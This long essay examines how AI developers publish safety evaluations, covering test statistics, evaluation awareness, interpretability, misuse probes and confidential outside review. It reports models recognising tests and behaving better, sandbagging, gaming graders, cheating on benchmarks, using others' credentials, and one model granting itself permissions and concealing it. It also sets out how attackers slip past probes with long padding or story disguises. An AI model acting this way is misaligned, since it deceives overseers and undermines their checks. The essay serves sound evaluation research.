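When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018, they doubted that any standard format could prevent misleading accounts. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many existing tests were of limited use as indicators of a model's capabilities or safety.

The blogger nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was secretly deceptive, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the Claude 4 system card. If a company released a deceptive model after wrongly concluding that it had done enough checks, nostalgebraist asked, "Wouldn't its 'system card' look a whole lot like this document?"

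The strength of this objection depends on how often a deceptive model would pass the tests. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. If honest models pass 95% of the time and deceptive models pass 90% of the time, a pass should barely change the reader's mind:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

If only half of deceptive models passed, the estimate would fall to about 5.5%. A model card can therefore report a pass accurately and still mislead, because readers don't know what share of deceptive models would have failed, and developers usually don't either.

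In 2026, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, was unsure whether existing techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. The researcher wanted Anthropic and other developers to fix the problems with their alignment assessments or acknowledge those problems more clearly.

In the explanations discussed here, no developer cites false confidence as a reason to withhold a valid result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two other reasons for withholding information: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to leave BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 results after parts of the test got into the training data. OpenAI had good reason to think the score would mislead,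 and it told readers what it had left out and why.

### What a perfect score can show

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests and it handles every one safely. If the trials are independent and representative of real use, and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^100. The usual way to find the highest failure rate compatible with the result is to ask which p would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

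(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The test can't rule out a 3% failure rate, although the model's true rate may be zero. At 3%, the model would fail about 30,000 times in a million such requests.

When a model completes a large number of trials, n, without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, it could still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses, and a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing, suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. A perfect score on a 100-conversation test would still be compatible with a 3% failure rate.

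Real tests often provide less information than one would expect from the number of trials. If the 100 requests are ten rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, the testers have effectively run about ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26%. Attackers also search for a request that works rather than sending a representative sample, and once they find one, they can reuse and share it.

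### Weak elicitation and unrepresentative tasks

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, collected examples where they apparently hadn't. In one, other researchers raised the score on a set of Meta's cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100% through better elicitation. Stein-Perlman objected that Meta had claimed to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities with tests that could not do so, although he didn't think its model had them.

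Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. A reader who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do for a researcher who can pick the best of several answers.

Even a well-elicited score may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who worked on *Evaluation Cards*, said the problem gets worse as testers move from a model to a system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

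Conversation length alone can make a safety test unrepresentative. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of harmful messages, independently each time. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% over five such messages (1 − 0.98^5) and about 33% over 20. Users can also build up to a harmful request gradually. In its November 2026 advice on testing, Anthropic warned that a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

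Unrepresentative tasks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded that the biology tests it examined did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, partly because the tests arguably miss the physical difficulties of the work. In the Active Site trial, for example, novices gained little from models from a generation that had beaten most virologists on written questions. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stronger safeguards, because the tests made the risk plausible.

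### Badly chosen measures and training towards the test

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. The post points out that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. It says that safety evaluations, unlike capability tests, measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be. This includes unintended harm, such as giving a wrong answer to a user who asks for the right dose of a drug.

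A refusal rate is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how well a model handles sensitive requests. A model that refuses every message about suicide could get a perfect score on a refusal test while failing every user who needed support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. A developer that published only the rate of compliance with harmful requests could make its model look safer by making it refuse more requests overall, including harmless ones.

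Ryan reports that Anthropic also warned about seemingly minor choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice and how testers arrange the answers. Developers often use a model to grade the answers, and the wellbeing guidance lists as a common fault having a model grade itself or a related model. A grader with the same blind spot as the tested model may mark a harmful answer as safe. The guidance also warns against tests so easy that all leading models score about the same.

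Training a model towards a test can make the results misleading in the same way as leaking a safeguard test, because the model may have learned to handle only the prompts it trained on. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Anthropic considered the problem in its February 2026 risk report, in a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk".

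OpenAI often builds a fixed test after it discovers a particular failure, then runs that test on later models. This is a sensible way to check whether an old problem has returned, but it provides little evidence about problems nobody has found. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company also monitors models doing real work and gives AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. The auditors change the tasks as they search, and they have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. Readers who see good scores on the fixed tests should also want to know what the auditors found.

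Models can also cheat on a test without any special training, for instance by finding the answers online, and this can inflate their published scores. According to the changelog for the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection software found three more cases of cheating. It also revised the model's scores on BrowseComp, a web-research test, for the same reason.

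### Evaluation awareness

Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation", according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier models might have recognised that tests were fictional and played along, which cast doubt on older results too, including unfavourable ones.

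Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Among the limitations of that case, it lists the possibility that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that if models recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of alignment. Models may also understand Anthropic's monitoring better than researchers think, which would make it harder to be confident that they can't exploit its gaps.

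The risk report connects this to sandbagging. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring, and a person could also instruct it to underperform. Anthropic says it can't rule this out. It has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It also plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after deployment.

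Evaluation awareness has since increased. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate in the card of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

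That omission matters more than the 43% itself. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 43% of tests and never misbehaves in the tests it recognises. The tests would show a misbehaviour rate of 0.57 × 2%, or about 1.1%, which is just over half the true rate. But if the model recognises 95% of the tests for the most serious misbehaviour, because those scenarios look the most contrived, a true rate of 2% would appear as 0.1%. A developer could report the same overall recognition rate in both cases.

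Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI studied models that do a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is evaluating them, and was surprised to find that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it was a poor estimate of how often they fail in real use.

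A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a test. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of an incident with Mythos 5. The model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", but the environment was real. Developers can't assume that evaluation awareness only makes test results look better than they should.

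### From a test result to a safety claim

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman's main criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was that they usually didn't explain how their published results, which were often strong, supported their conclusion that their models weren't too dangerous.

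One of his examples was OpenAI's report on four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one, which OpenAI described as approaching saturation, and matched or clearly beat the human experts on the rest. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It did not explain why these scores fell short of showing that ability, or what scores would have changed its conclusion.

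Another example is Anthropic's cybersecurity testing of Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks. The company reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Stein-Perlman reasoned that Opus 4 must have done very well. Anthropic nevertheless said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's unexplained conclusion may still have been correct, and the Active Site trial later gave it some support. But readers in 2025 did not have that evidence, so they had to trust OpenAI's judgement. The published scores made that judgement look better supported than it was.

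Model cards from late 2026 partly address the criticism. OpenAI no longer claims that its best models lack dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, so its case for releasing them now depends on safeguards, and readers need evidence of how well those work. Google's wording about Gemini 4 Argon is at least more cautious than the claims Stein-Perlman criticised.

Anthropic has gone furthest in explaining its reasoning about misalignment. Its August risk report divides the argument into eight claims, one of which is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The evidence for this claim is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. A reader who distrusts the tests because of evaluation awareness can see what other evidence supports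 the claim. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this argument for METR. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summed up the review's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

Anthropic still leaves out the step Stein-Perlman asked for on dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz called its decisions about thresholds "a function of vibes", although he thought most of them were good. He compared the steady rise in scores to water slowly heating around a frog, and doubted that Anthropic's method would identify a sudden change in the models' capabilities before it happened.

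### Would silence be safer?

Withholding results prevents false confidence only if readers are suspicious of the omission, and many people in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment were not suspicious enough. AI customers may likewise assume that a popular model with no published safety results is about as safe as any other, which would give them false confidence with no published test to criticise.

Outsiders also need to see a bad argument to correct it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could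 point to the survey because Anthropic had published its evidence as well as its conclusion.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report also downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February and disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for eleven months. Anyone who relied on the February verdict may have been overconfident until August, which is a real drawback of publishing it. But because both verdicts were public, readers could see that the first no longer held and ask what had changed.

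When a company withholds information, outsiders often can't tell caution from concealment. They can't distinguish a developer that hides the result of a weak test for fear of misleading people from one that hides a bad result. The August report did disclose an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested several good reasons for not releasing it. It might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up Anthropic's rivals. He could consider these explanations because the company had disclosed that the model existed and how it scored.

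The false-confidence argument is a much stronger reason to change how developers publish results than to withhold them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand results and use them responsibly. In response to the weaknesses of safety tests, Anthropic recommended deciding what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. STREAM already recommends much of this to developers for tests in chemistry and biology.

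For the 100-trial test, a developer could write: "We saw no failures in 100 trials. This does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%, and we did not test long conversations." That is more useful than a score of 100% alone or no score. If the developer knows that a test is invalid, it can leave out the score and explain why, as OpenAI did with BIG-bench.

Such warnings help only if people read and understand them. A customer may remember the 100% and forget the 3%, especially if the score is in a headline and the warning is on page 140. None of the studies discussed here measures whether reading a system card leaves people overconfident in the model. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly giving readers a score alone, a score with its limits, or no result, and asking each group how often they expect the model to fail. If readers who saw the limits were still more overconfident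 than those who saw no result, that would be some evidence for withholding results, though developers would have reason to try moving the warning next to the score first.

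## How much interpretability work on deployed models is published, and why not more?

Developers can use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it detects a test. Anthropic has published interpretability findings in its system cards since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Google DeepMind has published research that informed a safeguard in Gemini. Outsiders can't verify most of these results because they can't examine the models themselves.

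### How researchers look inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record or change the activations, but the raw numbers mean little to a person.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in the activations. Researchers might collect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack and prompts that don't, record the activations for both, and train the probe to tell them apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

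score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are the activations for one token, and the w values are the weights the probe has learned. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of a chosen property. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by adding together a few "features" from a very large set:

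x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text where it is strongest. The label is an interpretation and may fit only part of what activates the feature.

Researchers use interventions to test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. In one kind, called steering, they add a multiple of the feature to the model's activations, or subtract one, while the model is running. Too small a change has no effect, and too large a change makes the model produce nonsense.

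### A worked example from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes using all three methods to investigate whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, even when it didn't write that it had.

The researchers compared an early snapshot of the model with the final one on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. They picked out four features that had become more active during training, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Software wrote most of the study's feature labels, but people rewrote these four.

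They then suppressed these features, six others, and four directions they found by comparing pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They tested the effects on 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to do something wrong.

Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of its responses and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of cases. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that showed its own misconduct, but it deleted them without comment after the researchers suppressed one direction.

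The researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect. Steering may still have caused the misbehaviour by damaging the model's reasoning, or because the chosen directions combined test recognition with ethical behaviour. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get visible effects, and 8–9% was the highest of 14 results, so the typical effect was smaller.

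The results also varied between tests. Suppression raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero on a test about financial crime. Without any steering, the four features predicted good and bad behaviour only weakly in 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but not that the model was secretly misaligned, since recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles. Transformer, an AI news site, also stressed in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that the results did not suggest secret misalignment. Anthropic noted that the steered model still misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios. That comparison is weak, because the steered model's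 9% rate has a 95% interval of about 5% to 16%, which includes 11%. The comparison on research sabotage is much stronger, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved there more than 40% of the time.

The evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, and readers can see where that conclusion is uncertain because the company published its controls and failed attempts. Anthropic also recommended that white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, become standard in pre-release safety testing.

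### Anthropic's later system cards

Anthropic included a white-box section in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model. The features it found had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

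In one case, the model inserted code to give itself permission to edit something it shouldn't have been able to access, then concealed what it had done and described the concealment as tidying up. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and a tool that turns activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for that step, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Someone who read only the model's explanation could have missed the concealment.

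Anthropic said such cover-ups were extremely rare, and they seem to have occurred only in earlier versions of the model. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong, and it is easy to read too much into feature labels. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when the model emptied files it had no tool to delete, but this doesn't show that the model felt guilt.

All Things How reports that Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for what appears to be the Claude Opus 4.7 model card, and that deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release.

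In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), an agency blog that reviewed the Mythos 5 card, reports that the model was aware of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where it had a high risk of gaming the grader. The model almost never mentioned this awareness in writing, so researchers could detect it only with interpretability tools.

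By November, Anthropic was using these tools to score whole audits. For the Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more, which 43% of transcripts received, meant that awareness appeared to affect a choice. Scores from 2 to 5 meant weak evidence or no connection to the model's actions, and cheema complained that Anthropic's incomplete disclosure left it unclear how common evaluation awareness was overall.

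The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gave the kind of estimate that cheema found largely missing from the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic may not have repeated the experiment, or it may have left out the result.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used interpretability to detect misuse as well as to study models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model check every request might double a company's costs, but a probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that the main model has already produced. The best probes performed about as well as language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

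The hardest problem was handling long prompts. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and each ordinary token a score of −1, and flags any prompt with an average above zero. A harmful request of 100 tokens averages 5. If an attacker adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses the attack. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch it, but then a few misleading tokens can trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues' main solution was to average the scores over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average.

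The table shows some of their results. The second and third probes also use a small neural network, so the differences don't come only from how they combine the scores.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
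| Probe using ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a checker | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the attacks in the last column by rewriting harmful requests as stories. The ten-token probe's overall error rate was only 2.6% because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense for a product in which attacks are rare, but a reader who saw only the 2.6% would not know that the probe missed more than two-fifths of the disguised attacks.

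Combining the two kinds of detector gave a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide uncertainty. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But they ran their main tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the deployed probes may differ from the ones they tested. The paper therefore explains the safeguard well but does not report how often the current version fails.

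### Other developers

The *AI Transparency Atlas* listed no interpretability studies for Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI in 2025. It covered documents for particular models, so these companies may have done such research without publishing it, or published it elsewhere. Google's work on probes, for example, appeared in a research paper.

OpenAI's results on chain-of-thought monitoring for GPT-6.2 are a different kind of evidence because they concern text the model writes. Such monitoring can't reliably catch something that affects a model's behaviour but never appears in its chain of thought, like most of Mythos 5's awareness of being graded.

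### DeepMind's negative results

One reason to publish less is that the methods can mislead. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in prompts. They used Gemma 2 9B, a model with public weights. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

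Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, which suggests that it was discarding relevant information.

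The features did help the researchers find flaws in their data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. Fixing those flaws may have improved the linear probes' results, so the comparison was slightly biased against the autoencoders. The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, but still thought they could help investigate unexplained behaviour in models.

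In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions and found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at spotting bad data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers wrote that they had repeatedly believed promising results at first, only for the improvements to disappear once they found a strong simple method for comparison. A developer rushing to finish a system card might stop before making that comparison.

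These findings don't refute Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which used features to change behaviour rather than to classify prompts. Some of the directions that changed the model's behaviour came from pairs of prompts, without an autoencoder. The negative results are a bigger problem for reassuring claims about a model. If an autoencoder discards information, a developer that finds no active "deception" feature can't conclude that the model isn't being deceptive.

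Linear probes were almost perfect in the 2025 test, but the simple averaging probe in Google's 2026 study missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Any claim that a probe works therefore needs a description of the prompts it worked on.

### Other reasons for publishing less

Smith and colleagues published their results online as a set of informal notes. They said they didn't write a formal paper because they didn't consider the results "a good fit" for one. The other reasons below are mostly inferences, because the companies have not said they withheld interpretability findings on these grounds.

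**Outsiders can't repeat the work.** Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of Claude or Gemini, so other researchers can't record the activations. Developers may see less point in publishing results that nobody else can check. But outsiders can sometimes test a related prediction about behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice called the work very tentative, and the comparison used one environment. The result still gives some independent support to Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable 5.2's underlying model.

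**Details could reveal a model's design.** Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture or training methods of Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Kramár and colleagues described the layer they used only as one "from the middle of the model" and did not give the number of activations per token. They may have been protecting Gemini's design, though they didn't say so. Most findings can be reported without such details. One feature in the Sonnet 4.5 card is numbered 1,016,802, so the autoencoder probably had more than a million features. But Anthropic chose the number of features when it built the autoencoder, and that number reveals little about Claude.

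**Interpretability work is slow.** Training a probe directly on long prompts cost Google 22 times as much as training it on short ones. Anthropic said it had not fully resolved its finding about deception before release, but it published the finding anyway. Lack of time is therefore a better reason to label a result as preliminary than to leave it out. Time also becomes less of an obstacle once a company has built its tools. Anthropic, for example, has reported scores from its white-box audits for four models, including Mythos 5.2.

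### What could a system card require now?

If lawmakers had passed a disclosure law in early 2025, it might have required developers to report results from sparse autoencoders, just as DeepMind was losing confidence in that method. Lawmakers would do better to require developers to describe whatever interpretability work they did, rather than require a particular method.

The least demanding rule would require a developer to state whether it examined the model's internals and, if so, which version it examined and what it was trying to learn. A developer that did no interpretability work on the model could comply by saying so.

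A developer should have to publish more when it uses an interpretability finding to argue that a model is safe. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic draws on interpretability research, along with monitoring and external tests, because the latest models' suspicion that they are being tested makes their behaviour harder to predict. To judge such a finding, readers need to know how many prompts and features the researchers tried, how large the typical and largest effects were, what happened when they used random features, and whether a simpler method worked equally well. Anthropic published most of this for Sonnet 4.5 without revealing the model's design.

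The rule should not require a model to pass an interpretability test. Nobody has shown that current methods can reliably find a dangerous goal or a hidden ability, so a pass could give false confidence. A developer could instead publish a prediction that outsiders can check, such as how much the model's behaviour should change when a prompt describes the situation as a test.

The case for such a rule is strongest for companies that keep their weights private. If Meta publishes a model's weights, university researchers can study the model even without interpretability findings from Meta, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic or Google can study the internals of Claude or Gemini.

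## Can outsiders check results that the public does not see?

A developer can show its evidence to an evaluator, an auditor or a government that agrees to keep some of it confidential. The public then relies on the reviewer's conclusion. The EU already works partly this way, since developers send the AI Office detailed results that the public doesn't see. In the United States, companies and officials set up several confidential arrangements in 2026, and one of them soon led to a public disagreement about how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

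### What each side wants to keep private

Evaluators have secrets too, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out. Let P_M be the information that the developer (M, for model owner) wants to keep from the evaluator (E), and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. P_E and R_M are the same things the other way round. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

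P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In words, each side needs at least one thing that the other wants to hide. The table gives the main examples.

| Information | Who wants it private, and why | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | The developer, because a thief could copy the model | To study the model's internals |
| Architecture and training methods | The developer, because rivals could use them | To explain the model's behaviour and suggest fixes |
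| Training data | The developer, because of its commercial value, personal data or copyright claims | To check whether the model has already seen the test |
| A version without safeguards | The developer, because it could do harm if it leaked | To measure what the model can do |
| Test questions and methods | The evaluator, because the developer could train towards them | To check that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits |

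Most outside evaluators send their questions to a model running on the developer's servers, so they have to trust the developer not to record the questions. This is why the makers of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their most secret set.

An AI developer could have outsiders test one version of a model and then sell another. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the car ran. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect tests, because it usually knows when an outside test is happening and controls the model throughout. Giving each version an arbitrary identification number would partly address the risk, because outsiders could check that the two versions match without learning anything about the design. They would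 still have to trust the developer to assign the numbers honestly, unless cryptographers find a practical way to prove the match.

Letting outside evaluators see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers is useful and carries little risk. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 70% directly. An evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 80 attempts to estimate it to within ten percentage points. The probabilities can reveal some details of a model's design, but Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could address that risk.

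Evaluators have little bargaining power when testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to be tested. But developers have reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. The May attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case.

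Secrecy about evaluators' methods can also make a test worse. After METR's predecessor audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information. The evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would stay more independent.

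### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts data in memory. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions. The computer then runs the test, and neither side can read what the other loaded.

OpenMined, which builds privacy software, tried an outside check with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions in place of secret ones. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. However, the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which the developer of a leading model would probably not allow.

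By November 2026, researchers from Google, OpenMined, Singapore's AI safety institute and two other organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the AILuminate benchmark, while keeping the model's weights and the software that runs it confidential. They believe the test, reported in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), was the first of its kind to combine one organisation's proprietary model with another's closed benchmark.

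The pilot used a small, older model, and benchmarks are the easiest kind of evaluation to run inside an enclave. An enclave can't be used to interview staff or to judge whether a score supports a claim about safety. The public also has less to examine, because outsiders can see neither the questions nor the model, so someone would have to vouch for the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping tests secret only as far as the subject requires.

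### What governments and auditors see

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the testing framework by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither they nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public did not learn which standards officials applied or how the model performed.

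Officials may need to keep some tests secret, especially those based on classified information about weapons, but that is a poor reason to keep the whole framework secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on private reviewers. According to Anthropic, the six companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by giving a reviewer extensive access, even if the reviewer published nothing.

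Illinois has added an audit requirement to a law that Ziosi and her co-authors describe as inspired by California's SB 53. A legal duty gives auditors more bargaining power, because a developer can reject one auditor's terms but can't refuse an audit altogether. Readers benefit directly if auditors have to publish their findings, but if the findings go only to the company or the state, readers benefit only when someone acts on them.

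### Embedded evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees work laptops, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access.

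| Level | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
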